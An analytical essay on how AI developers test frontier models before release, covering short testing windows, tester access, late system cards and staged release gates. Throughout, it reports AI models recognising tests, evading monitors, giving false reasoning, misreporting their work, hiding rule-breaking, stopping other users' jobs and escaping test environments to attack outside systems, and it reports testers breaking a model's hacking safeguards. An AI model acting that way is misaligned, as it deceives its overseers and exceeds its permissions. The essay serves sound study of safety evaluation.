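The value of extra runs depends on how rare the behaviour is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester can make 500 independent runs a day. If the model misbehaves in one run in 1,000, the tester has a 78% chance of seeing it at least once in three days and is almost certain to see it in 20. If it misbehaves in one run in 10,000, the chance is 14% after three days and 63% after 20. The AI Security Institute gave such rarity as one reason its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 might miss sabotage. It also warned that the model might misbehave only when confident it would not be caught, in which case repeating the same test would help little.

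As models outgrow existing tests, outside testers also learn less in the same amount of time. METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model misinterpreted some nuanced instructions, but it did well enough that METR couldn't set a limit without developing more hard tasks.

Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The model had roughly reached the scores that used to separate safe models from those that might automate a junior researcher's work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do that job. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company was basically proceeding "on the basis of vibes", and argues that a developer whose model passes every test for a dangerous ability should presume the model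 has it or admit that better tests were needed. The impressions of experienced staff may still be more accurate than an outdated test, but outsiders can't check them.

Better tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a hacking test that used serious, unpublished software flaws. Each flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000, an expense that an extra month of access would not cover.

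Long testing windows take up the developer's staff time and may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues think companies could reduce the work by following standard procedures and appointing one person to deal with testers, and that technical controls could limit the risk of leaks. These measures don't shorten the tests, so the release is still delayed if it has to wait for the results.

Starting tests earlier would avoid some of the delay, but the version tested might later change. The AI Security Institute partly dealt with this problem for Claude Opus 4.6 by testing an early checkpoint, then confirming that its conclusions also appeared to hold for the final model. A developer could extend this approach by giving testers several weeks with an early version and a few days to repeat the most important tests on the final one. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues for testing during training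 because a capable misaligned model could already do harm inside the company.

Testers ask for longer windows, and the case for them is plausible, but nobody has measured how many findings the extra weeks would add. An extra week might produce a serious discovery or only a more precise version of the first result.

### Missing information and computing power

METR was short of information as well as time when it assessed Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's card quotes METR as saying it received "a small amount" of additional information about the model's capabilities. METR judged the model likely unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would require more time, tests and information from the developer.

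In the card's executive summary, Anthropic says only that METR's testing was consistent with the company's own conclusion. This is accurate, but it omits that METR could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. The full statement appears later in the card.

Developers can help testers interpret such results without handing over every file. Charnock and colleagues describe how OpenAI attested that METR's findings didn't contradict its own internal results. An attestation takes little time and reveals few secrets, but METR still had to trust the company that built the model. Charnock and colleagues place this kind of attestation at the low end of a scale. Further up, a company would describe its methods and sample sizes, and at the top it would share full test reports and the records of attacks on the model.

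More information can also reduce the time testers need. A tester who knows which tools the model will have after release doesn't need to guess which ones to include. If the developer shares the records of an earlier failed test, the tester can see whether the model refused the task, lacked the skill or ran into a software fault. This information helps most when time is short, but testers also need time to read it.

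Testers' access to the model also affects what they can find. Many can only send it requests and read its replies, which researchers call black-box access. Testers with deeper access can also retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities or examine the numbers inside it while it works, which can reveal behaviour they would otherwise miss. But deeper access increases the risk that trade secrets will leak, and testers need time to use it well.

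Some testers have trouble sending enough requests even with black-box access. According to Axios, they often share a single connection with a usage cap, which they quickly reach. Such a team could have access for a week and spend much of it waiting. Computing limits also affected the AI Security Institute's hacking tests of Claude Mythos 5. The institute, a well-equipped government body, said the model would probably have done better with a higher limit on the amount of text it could process and produce, which makes this a published example of weak elicitation.

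Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that outside testers depend on companies to give them access voluntarily and therefore have to "stay on their good side". He attributes short testing windows and limited connections to this dependence. It could also discourage testers from complaining publicly, so the limits they publish may understate the problem. But testers don't bear the burden of a delayed release, so they may ask for more time or access than a release decision requires.

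### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests models for signs of misalignment, such as deception or sabotage. It received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another the following Monday. Anthropic released the model on Thursday 5 February, so Apollo had at most eight working days with the second checkpoint. miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated it had less time to test than these dates suggest.

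Apollo found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model often said it thought it was being tested, a behaviour known as verbalised evaluation awareness. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so Apollo could learn little from the model's good behaviour. Apollo believed it would need substantial further experiments to learn much more, and expected them to take significant time to develop. It decided not to give a formal assessment "at this stage".

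Anthropic reported this in a separate section of the card. It said that the work with Apollo "did not yield conclusive results", then printed a summary that Apollo had co-written and endorsed. The summary gave the dates of the two checkpoints, the preliminary observations and the reason for stopping, and ended with a warning not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic added that it was still interested in further testing with Apollo and other organisations.

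Anthropic reported this incomplete work honestly. It could have written only that Apollo had found no egregious misalignment, which was true, but readers would have taken that as reassurance. Letting Apollo help write the summary made such selective reporting much harder.

The section is easy to miss, though, because it appears on page 119. The card's one-page abstract describes the model as well aligned and doesn't mention any outside tester, so someone who reads only the abstract won't learn that a specialist examined the model and declined to assess it.

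The AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days and found no sabotage of safety research. The model mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was a test, it chose correctly 80% of the time. The institute warned that awareness of being tested might have affected the model's behaviour. It also noted that it had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios and hadn't tested for other kinds of dangerous behaviour.

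Apollo and the institute probably saw such different rates of spoken awareness because they used different tests. Both responses were defensible. The institute published some evidence along with its weaknesses, while Apollo declined to put its name to a result that it thought meant little.

Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment, and Apollo considered the available work too weak to support one. Apollo said that useful experiments would take time, but it didn't say that Anthropic's release date stopped it from finding something. Evaluation awareness is an open research problem that another month might not have solved.

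Anthropic's own testers also worked "under time pressure", and used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse results and fix problems. A misaligned model could use such work to hide its abilities. Anthropic thought this risk was not significant in this case, because it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. But the tests behind this conclusion were part of the process that the model had helped to repair, so the argument is partly circular. Anthropic also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams may accept code changes that they don't fully understand.

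### A safeguard test still running at release

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. The AI Security Institute was still testing Fable's hacking safeguards when Anthropic released it.

The institute had the final launch version of these safeguards, which avoided the problem of testing a different checkpoint. Within a few hours, its staff found a way to get the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task. They couldn't reliably get it to complete a long task, and were changing the attack to try to do so.

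The institute called these "interim results from a compressed testing window". It had also needed to adapt its methods to long tasks, so it warned against using the time its staff took to measure the strength of the safeguards. Anthropic printed the statement and added that testing was "ongoing at time of release".

Anthropic also had evidence from a public competition, in which people had made about 100,000 attempts to break similar safeguards on another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic estimated that these attempts took about 1,000 hours. The participants found two ways round the safeguards for particular tasks, but no general method. Anthropic concluded that the safeguards were extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

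The institute's findings don't contradict this conclusion, because completing a few steps of an attack is much easier than completing all of it. But its staff had made steady progress in just over two days and were still working on the harder problem. If they had solved it a week later, the result would have mattered to the decision to release Fable to everyone.

This is nearly a clear case of early sign-off, but Anthropic had invited open-ended testing at the institute's discretion, so there may have been no agreed finishing point. Releasing the model could still have been reasonable. After release, Anthropic can change safeguards that run on its own computers, and it promised to respond quickly if a general method became public. That reduces the possible harm from an unfinished test, though it doesn't help with misuse before the company notices it.

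The card gave an honest account of the gap, with enough detail for readers to disagree with the decision. It didn't specify how many more days the institute wanted or what result would have made Anthropic wait.

### Late and missing reports

Early users can learn about unfinished tests from a model's card only if the card is available when they start using the model. In 2025 some developers published cards late or not at all. Google offered an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

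OpenAI's reason makes sense if the company had already tested a more capable model thoroughly, but it lets the company decide which models need a report. Google could point out that its first release was experimental, though people outside the company could already use it. A developer that publishes a model card late may have finished the tests on time and taken longer to write them up, but outsiders can't tell until the card is published.

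The rules, at least, have improved somewhat since then, because California's law now sets a deadline for the report. In July 2026, Anthropic said that it publishes a system card alongside each model release, but that it may omit some slow tests for models that don't extend the frontier. These include studies of how much a model helps people, so a card can be published on time but cover less. We can't tell from Anthropic's practice whether Google and xAI have changed theirs.

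Even cards published on time still report the length of access poorly. In the May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the AI Security Institute's findings and limits in detail but doesn't say how long the institute had. METR's statement in the card for Claude Mythos 5, which came out 12 days later, also doesn't say how long METR had. Adding the first and last day of testing would take one line and wouldn't reveal trade secrets.

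A card published on time may also depend on a document published later. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it was unsure how much longer it could rule out the ability to automate AI research, so it had prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Anthropic published the report on 10 February, five days after the release. The people who decided on the release could therefore have used the report's reasoning before the public could examine it.

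A card that is complete on release day can still contain mistakes that take months to find. In June 2026, Anthropic discovered a fault in a test that measured how much a model could speed up the training of a small AI model. The fault affected all past runs, because the speed depended on which processor each run happened to use. Anthropic fixed the test and reran it on ten models. The original card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reported a 16.53-fold speed-up, which was also a misprint for 22.33. The corrected test gave 35.52, more than twice the published figure. All three figures were far above the four-fold speed-up that Anthropic equated with four to eight hours of human work, so the error probably didn't affect the safety decision. The correction appeared in the card for a different model.

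## Cases in which a schedule met unfinished tests

System cards and access dates seldom show why a test ended when it did. The main evidence comes from what employees have told journalists and companies have admitted. Three of the four best-documented cases are from OpenAI and one is from Anthropic. In the last of the four, OpenAI held the model back.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and speech, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush a new set of safety tests to meet the launch date the company's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The testers ran the tests in one week.

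A member of OpenAI's preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the schedule had been tight and that the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said OpenAI hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Both sides agree on the week-long schedule but disagree about whether it was sensible. The party invitation suggests that the leaders, like many employees, expected the model to pass, but it doesn't prove that the leaders would have ignored a bad result.

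The week covered only part of the testing. According to the system card that OpenAI published in August 2024, outside experts began attacking early versions of the model in March and continued until late June. OpenAI also held back the new voice features at launch, so some of the later testing still took place before the public could use them. But OpenAI did not publish the card until nearly three months after the first users had access to the model.

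In April 2025, days before the release of o3, the Financial Times reported a much larger cut in testing time. GPT-4, released in 2023, was tested for six months, whereas staff and outside groups were given days to test o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing. People involved in the o3 tests described them as less thorough and short of resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted faster releases to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the Financial Times report.

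If the tester is right about the two months, a team that stopped after a week would have cleared GPT-4 without knowing about those capabilities. But GPT-4's testers were working out their methods as they went. A later team that knows where to look might find the same capabilities in a day, though it would not have that advantage with a danger that no earlier model posed.

The contrast between six months and a few days is less reliable. OpenAI said it spent the six months making GPT-4 safer as well as testing it, while the few days refer to how long some testers had o3. METR had o3 for about three weeks.

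The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by retraining models on specialised data to see what a determined user could get from them. OpenAI had apparently done this only for older, weaker models. Its safety report for o3-mini said that GPT-4o could solve a biology task after such retraining, but gave no equivalent result for newer models. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints that it then continued to develop.

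OpenAI answered that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The Decoder reports that, according to OpenAI, no standard requires retraining and the company documents its methods openly.

These answers mostly defend a faster schedule rather than deny it. Automation addresses the complaint about short tests well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about retraining, which needs custom data and outside experts. The retraining complaint is also easier to check, because it concerns results missing from published reports. Those missing results fit the prediction that developers on a tight deadline drop the slow tests first, but they don't prove it, because OpenAI may have judged the retraining unnecessary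 rather than run out of time.

### The 2026 warnings about supervision of tests

Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of the New York Times reported a different kind of problem on 29 September 2026. DT Next carried their article, and The Straits Times in Singapore published it under the headline *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

Some months before July 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives with concerns that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the employees, OpenAI then added no security protocols. In July, OpenAI's models left their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

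The employees complained about how OpenAI supervised its tests. They didn't say it had skipped or shortened any. Testing quickly may even have given the person signing off a fuller set of results by the release date. The five gaps in testing don't cover this problem, because they all concern whether the results are good enough to support a decision. A model that can break into computers can do damage while somebody is testing it for that ability, and a check at release comes too late to prevent that.

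A deadline can therefore do harm in two ways, by cutting tests short or by pushing testers to run dangerous ones with too little supervision. If a company tries to fix the first problem only by requiring every planned test to finish before a fixed launch date, it can make the second worse, because its testers have even more reason to hurry.

The evidence for the warnings is good because the Times saw messages containing them. But the article doesn't quote the executives' reply or say which of them gave it, and the claim that no new protocols followed comes only from the workers. It does report that Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. The Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

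OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and had slowed some of its development. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security practices. In the remarks DT Next printed, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange about the release date.

Even if every detail is right, better monitoring might not have prevented the breach, because staff could have missed an alert or understood it too late. In September, OpenAI disclosed that a newer model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet, and a review of old records found other unauthorised access that nobody had noticed. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also reported models escaping from tests, so one company's response to two emails can't fully explain the problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety work, said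 the problem was in some sense specific to OpenAI, but that other developers were not much better.

Two employees also told the Times that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months, and that OpenAI had brushed them aside or acted too slowly. Outside security researchers said they got a similar response when they reported flaws in the company's systems. One of them, Patrick Wardle, said his report stalled until he contacted people he knew there, who were responsive. These accounts concern how the company handled warnings in general and provide little information about its release tests.

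After the breach, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks because, it said, "we wanted to take the time necessary" to meet its standards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking concerns. OpenAI then paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). By pausing evaluation too, OpenAI in effect admitted that the tests themselves could be dangerous.

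### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's case concerns use inside the company rather than a public launch. It is the best documented of the four because Anthropic published most of the facts itself, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview and in the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a separate analysis of the risk that the model would act against its developer's wishes.

The 24-hour alignment review came just before staff got wide access on 24 February 2026. Selected outside companies began using the model some weeks later, probably in March, and the limited release and both documents followed on 7 April.

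Anthropic had let staff use earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. It was more careful with this model because it saw signs of a large jump in ability. For 24 hours, it gave access only to a small group and kept the model out of tools in which it could act on its own, such as the coding program Claude Code. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. These included replaying a week of real requests from Anthropic staff, checking whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and trying to get it to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Research leaders reviewed the findings and then lifted the restrictions.

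The review found no evidence of consistent harmful goals and recommended going ahead. It also found some worrying traits. The model was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor. It sometimes claimed to have carried out steps it hadn't, or knowingly submitted incorrect proofs.

Worse behaviour appeared once staff were using the model. Anthropic counts a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, it stopped every other user's similar jobs, despite specific warnings to be careful. It also published internal technical material online against a user's wishes. In a few cases it broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first used these versions internally.

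The 24-hour limit explains only part of the failure. Anthropic says the short window encouraged the team to concentrate on the most blatant problems. It also says that its automated auditor, an AI system that invents test situations, has difficulty imitating very long working sessions, where the trouble occurred. Limiting access to a small group also made the tests less varied than ordinary use. A week-long review with the same auditor and the same few people would have had both weaknesses.

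Clear cover-ups occurred in fewer than one in a million recorded Claude Code sessions, so even a review that ran 100,000 sessions closely resembling ordinary use would have had at most about a 10% chance of seeing one. Attempts to get around restrictions were much more common, at somewhat under one in 10,000 responses. At close to that rate, 100,000 realistic runs would have produced several, so more realistic tests could have helped reveal these attempts even without a longer testing window.

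Anthropic changed the model's training in response to what it saw during internal use, and found no cover-ups as clear in the final version. The 24-hour review missed the worst problems, but it was more than earlier models had received at that stage. Anthropic still considers it worthwhile and plans to repeat it, adding a rehearsal on an earlier version and more tests inside the tools that staff actually use. However, Anthropic signed off on internal use early, giving staff access while the fuller alignment assessment was still in progress, and the resulting problems affected its own systems. Some outside pilot users also received the early versions, but they reported no serious incidents.

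Neither document mentions a launch date that required the review to finish within 24 hours. The company seems to have chosen the limit itself, so the case is better evidence about short reviews than about commercial pressure.

Anthropic found further problems late in its evaluations. Some oversights had put it at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and relying too much on the reasoning the model writes while it works. The risk update also mentions errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security. Anthropic judged that these posed no significant safety risk with this model, but that the same standard of care would not be enough for more capable ones. It wasn't confident that it had found every such problem.

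Anthropic's slower tests for biological weapons risk, in which experts questioned the model or people attempted tasks with its help, took so long that the company ran them on an earlier checkpoint. It compared the two versions' scores on automated tests to check that the final model had similar dangerous abilities. This approach is reasonable, and the card explains it openly, but it assumes that the automated tests would detect any change that would affect the slower tests' results.

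In April the company judged overall that the danger from misaligned behaviour was "very low, but higher than for previous models". It urged outside users not to deploy the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. It decided against general release mainly because of the model's skill at hacking, so the limited release doesn't show that the late findings about behaviour would have stopped a launch on their own.

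### The dispute over the 30-day rule

Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos 42 days after wide internal use of the model began. The version of its policy then in force gave the company 30 days to publish after determining that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, an online essay, concludes that Anthropic may have broken this rule, but that this is unclear.

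The 30 days begin when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, and the policy sets no deadline for reaching one. If Anthropic had reached it on the first day, the analysis would have been due around 25 March. If the company reached its conclusion after 8 March, or never reached it, it met the rule.

"Significant" is also open to interpretation. A critic can argue that a clear increase over the risk from public models is enough, while Anthropic could argue that a rise from one very low level to a slightly higher one isn't significant. The author asked Claude Opus 4.6, one of Anthropic's models, which answered that there was a strong case that the rule applied. The author considered this conclusion too confident.

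The essay makes a stronger case on a second rule, which requires an analysis whenever Anthropic publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. The system card cites this rule when it explains its risk analysis, which suggests that Anthropic treated the April release as a public deployment, although only selected organisations had access. Anthropic's announcement on 7 April said that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. If the April release was a public deployment, it is hard to see why the first partners' earlier access wasn't one too.

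A commenter on the essay objected that "public deployment" most naturally means a release that the public can use, and that no such release had happened. The card's wording might be left over from a draft written when Anthropic expected a general release. This is plausible, but it would mean that the policy had no specific rule for a model given only to selected outside companies. The essay includes no reply from Anthropic. On 2 April the company changed the comparison in the 30-day rule from its public models to models covered by an earlier risk report, but any March deadline had already passed.

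Whoever is right, Anthropic's eventual account was candid and listed failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered. But the rule let the company decide when the time limit began, so for six weeks nobody outside could read about the risks of a model already in use on its systems.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and to build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. On 28 September, a day before its developer conference, it announced that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model didn't accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without asking.

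Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. OpenAI gave up a launch it could have presented to software developers the next day. This is good evidence that companies don't always put the release date first.

But these tests had finished, with worrying results, so even a date rule would have stopped this release. The decision shows how OpenAI responded to those results, but not what it would do if a test were unfinished, such as a slow study that needed another two weeks.

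OpenAI was in the middle of its September pause, and reporters and officials were examining its earlier incidents, so a release that went wrong would have damaged its reputation more than usual. The pause on evaluations may also have left some of GPT-6.1 Astra's tests unfinished, but it is unclear from the reports whether the pause covered this model.

According to DT Next, OpenAI was acting on its own researchers' concerns when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The two employees who had warned about monitoring were less successful, which may be partly due to the kind of evidence they had. The researchers had test results that were worse than the previous model's, whereas the two employees were worried about what OpenAI wasn't watching. That would make them like the Challenger engineers, who could not quantify their concern about the cold. The timing also differed, because OpenAI held the model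 back after the Hugging Face breach, when everyone at the company knew what could go wrong.

Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, for professional use. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) the same day, whereas readers had to wait for GPT-4o's. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the card's findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, but they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested.

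OpenAI thus released GPT-6.2 Astra with a weakness related to one of the weaknesses that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. The problem may have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but readers would need both models' scores on the same tests to tell whether it met the same standard or OpenAI had lowered it. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting several unwelcome results plainly. He isn't reassured by scores that match GPT-6 Astra's, because he considers that model misaligned too and expects tests to become more misleading as models learn to recognise them.

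### What staff said in November

On 24 November, Axios published an account based on more than two dozen people with knowledge of internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Infobae's coverage of the account, many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful models, which were well ahead of the models they were selling. Some thought the problems could be solved technically, while others doubted it and argued that the companies should stop training new models.

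They described two main difficulties. Companies train models partly by rewarding them for success at tasks, and more capable models had become better at cheating to get the reward, even when this meant evading safety barriers. The most advanced models also revealed less of their reasoning, and some gave false reasoning to satisfy their monitors. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* adds that in some of the tests the sources described, keeping the models under control was difficult or at times impossible.

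If a model deceives its monitors, a team can finish every planned test and still learn too little. More time would help only if the team used it to develop better methods. The staff accounts are therefore more direct evidence of poor tests than of early sign-off, and the published summaries include no example of a test cut short by a particular launch date.

Some employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety. The allegation is serious and comes from people close to the decisions, but they spoke anonymously, and the summaries don't link it to a specific release. Other evidence shows that the concern extends beyond a few unhappy staff. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief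 executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The letter didn't call for an immediate slowdown, and it doesn't show how many staff share the more drastic views in the Axios report.

OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. In an earlier statement, on 18 November, it said it now holds models back when it needs more time, as it did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us". It had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that neither company had announced a general halt to releases.

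One option under discussion was to keep future models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the company's experience with Mythos Preview supports this. Developers also usually publish a system card when they release a model, so unless other rules required a report, outsiders would know less about the models that staff find most worrying.

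### Deadlines, defaults and vetoes

| Case | Deadline | What was unfinished or weak | What happened | Who could say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Launch date set by leaders | Danger tests done in one week | Release went ahead | Company leaders; the board could reverse them |
| o3, April 2025 | Planned April launch | Days for some testers, with few resources | Release went ahead | Company leaders; the board could reverse them |
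| OpenAI's tests before July 2026 | Planned model releases | Monitoring of the tests | Tests continued, without new protocols according to staff | Executives |
| Mythos Preview, February 2026 | 24-hour review | Realistic tests of long tasks | Wide internal use began | Research leaders |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned October launch | Nothing specific reported | Release stopped after bad results | Company leaders; the reports name no individual |

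No company in these cases publicly held a release solely because a planned test was still running. OpenAI came closest in November, when it said that it now holds models when it needs more time, but its example, GPT-6.1 Astra, had also produced bad results. None of the cases proves that a company knowingly cancelled a required test to meet a release date. The reports about GPT-4o and o3 describe hurried tests, and the missing retraining results have more than one possible explanation.

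The default was clearest for Mythos Preview, which stayed blocked from internal use until research leaders lifted the block. This was a better default than automatic access after 24 hours, but it still depended on leaders knowing what the review could not measure. The recommendation they had was based on about a dozen quick assessments, none of which covered the most serious behaviour.

For the OpenAI releases before 2026, company leaders held the formal power to refuse a launch and also set or approved the schedule. Testers could complain but could not stop a launch. The two employees in 2026 had no veto over testing either, and their emails left a record but did not change the outcome, as far as the Times could establish. With GPT-6.1 Astra, researchers' concerns did lead to a decision to stop. Public accounts don't show whether the researchers could have insisted on stopping if the leaders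 had disagreed.

Mythos Preview also provides the best evidence that an assessment can miss something important, because Anthropic could compare its findings from before and after wide use. The GPT-4 tester's account offers a similar comparison over time, but it comes from one anonymous person. For GPT-4o and o3, there is no similar account of a serious danger that a few more weeks of testing would have revealed before release, but this is weak reassurance because nobody ran the longer tests.

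### Which cases reach the press

People who think a release went smoothly have little reason to call a journalist. A dispute, an angry employee or an attack on another company makes a story much more likely. If a developer leaves a test unfinished and no harm follows, the case may go unreported.

The number of press stories about early sign-off is poor evidence of how common it is, as an invented example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 releases involve early sign-off and the press learns about half of them, which gives ten stories. The press also publishes complaints about four of the other 80 releases. Ten of the 14 stories, or 71%, then involve early sign-off, although the true share is 20%. Now suppose 60 releases involve early sign-off but staff reveal only one in six, which again gives ten stories, and the press publishes four more about the remaining 40 releases. Readers would see the same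 14 stories, but the true share would be 60%.

The evidence on delays has a similar bias. OpenAI had to explain what had happened to GPT-6.1 Astra because people expected it in October. A company that had announced no date could wait ten days for a slow study and leave no public trace. Such delays might be common or very rare, and press reports aren't enough to tell which.

The source of a case also affects how bad it looks. Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview runs to many pages because the company monitored its staff's use of the model and published what it found. A developer that skipped either step would have produced no case. OpenAI has had the largest known number of incidents, according to the Times, but it also receives more attention than most of its competitors and has several outspoken former employees. Three cases from OpenAI and one from Anthropic are therefore weak evidence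 of which company more often signs off before its tests are finished.

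## Staged gates and conditional approval

If a company has a single release gate and a slow safety test is late, it must either launch without the result or keep the model from everyone. Staged gates offer choices in between, because each gate allows wider use and requires more evidence than the one before. Other proposals change what happens when nobody decides, or let an approval expire. Developers adopted most of these ideas only in 2026, if at all, and nobody seems to have compared similar releases with and without them. The case for them therefore rests on argument and a few examples.

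### Gates before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues for earlier gates. A powerful AI model can harm outsiders before anyone buys it, whereas testing before sale makes sense for a car or a toy because the danger is mainly to the buyer. Thieves could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals its developers never intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. METR still considers tests before release necessary, but it also wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it and, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

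Part of the argument is that a company can withdraw a model from customers or staff, which ends the risks from their use, but withdrawing it doesn't prevent theft. Once the company has trained the model, somebody can steal the file even if nobody ever uses the model, so the gate before training is the one that matters for theft.

By July 2026, OpenAI had disclosed two incidents that a gate at public release could not have prevented. In one, its models attacked Hugging Face during a test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes the other, which OpenAI disclosed a day earlier and which involved another unreleased model. OpenAI had told the model to keep its benchmark results private, but it hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. OpenAI withdrew the model from staff, improved the safeguards and then put it back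 into internal use. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn, who wants testing to start during training, also wrote in July that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", Axios reported.

A full sequence has four gates. Before further training, the company needs a forecast of what the model will be able to do and evidence that it can contain the model. Before internal use, it needs automated tests of the current checkpoint for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. Before giving limited access to outside users, it also needs tests of the safeguards. Before general release, it needs the slow studies and whatever it learned from the first outside users.

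OpenAI now uses something close to this. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), it introduced a "blocking alignment evaluation" for GPT-6 Astra, which the model had to pass before staff could start using it. The three-stage process that OpenAI described in November also varies the protections by stage. During training, when the company knows least about how a model behaves, it relies on sealed computing environments with no live internet access. Later, it relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls around the model. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases, which suggests that they have some effect, but it has published nothing that would let outsiders measure that effect.

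Earlier gates rely on weaker evidence because the model will still change. The tests can also be dangerous, as in the Hugging Face attack. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing and tighter containment help, but it is hard to build a box that will hold something much smarter than its builders.

In all these arrangements the developer decides whether its own model passes each gate. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes eventually giving some of these decisions to a regulator. Companies would first notify the government of very large training runs, then submit a risk assessment, and in time might need approval before starting. At release, if the results didn't show that a model was acceptably safe, the regulator could order more tests, more safeguards or more training. Unlike the developer, the regulator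 would have no product to sell. But regulators can also have deadlines, as the US Food and Drug Administration does, and Belfield's outline doesn't say what happens if the regulator runs out of time.

### Safety cases as a condition for training

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The writer of a safety case starts with a claim such as "this model will not get out of its training environment", divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. An unfinished test leaves a claim without evidence, which is much easier to notice than a missing line in a list of scores.

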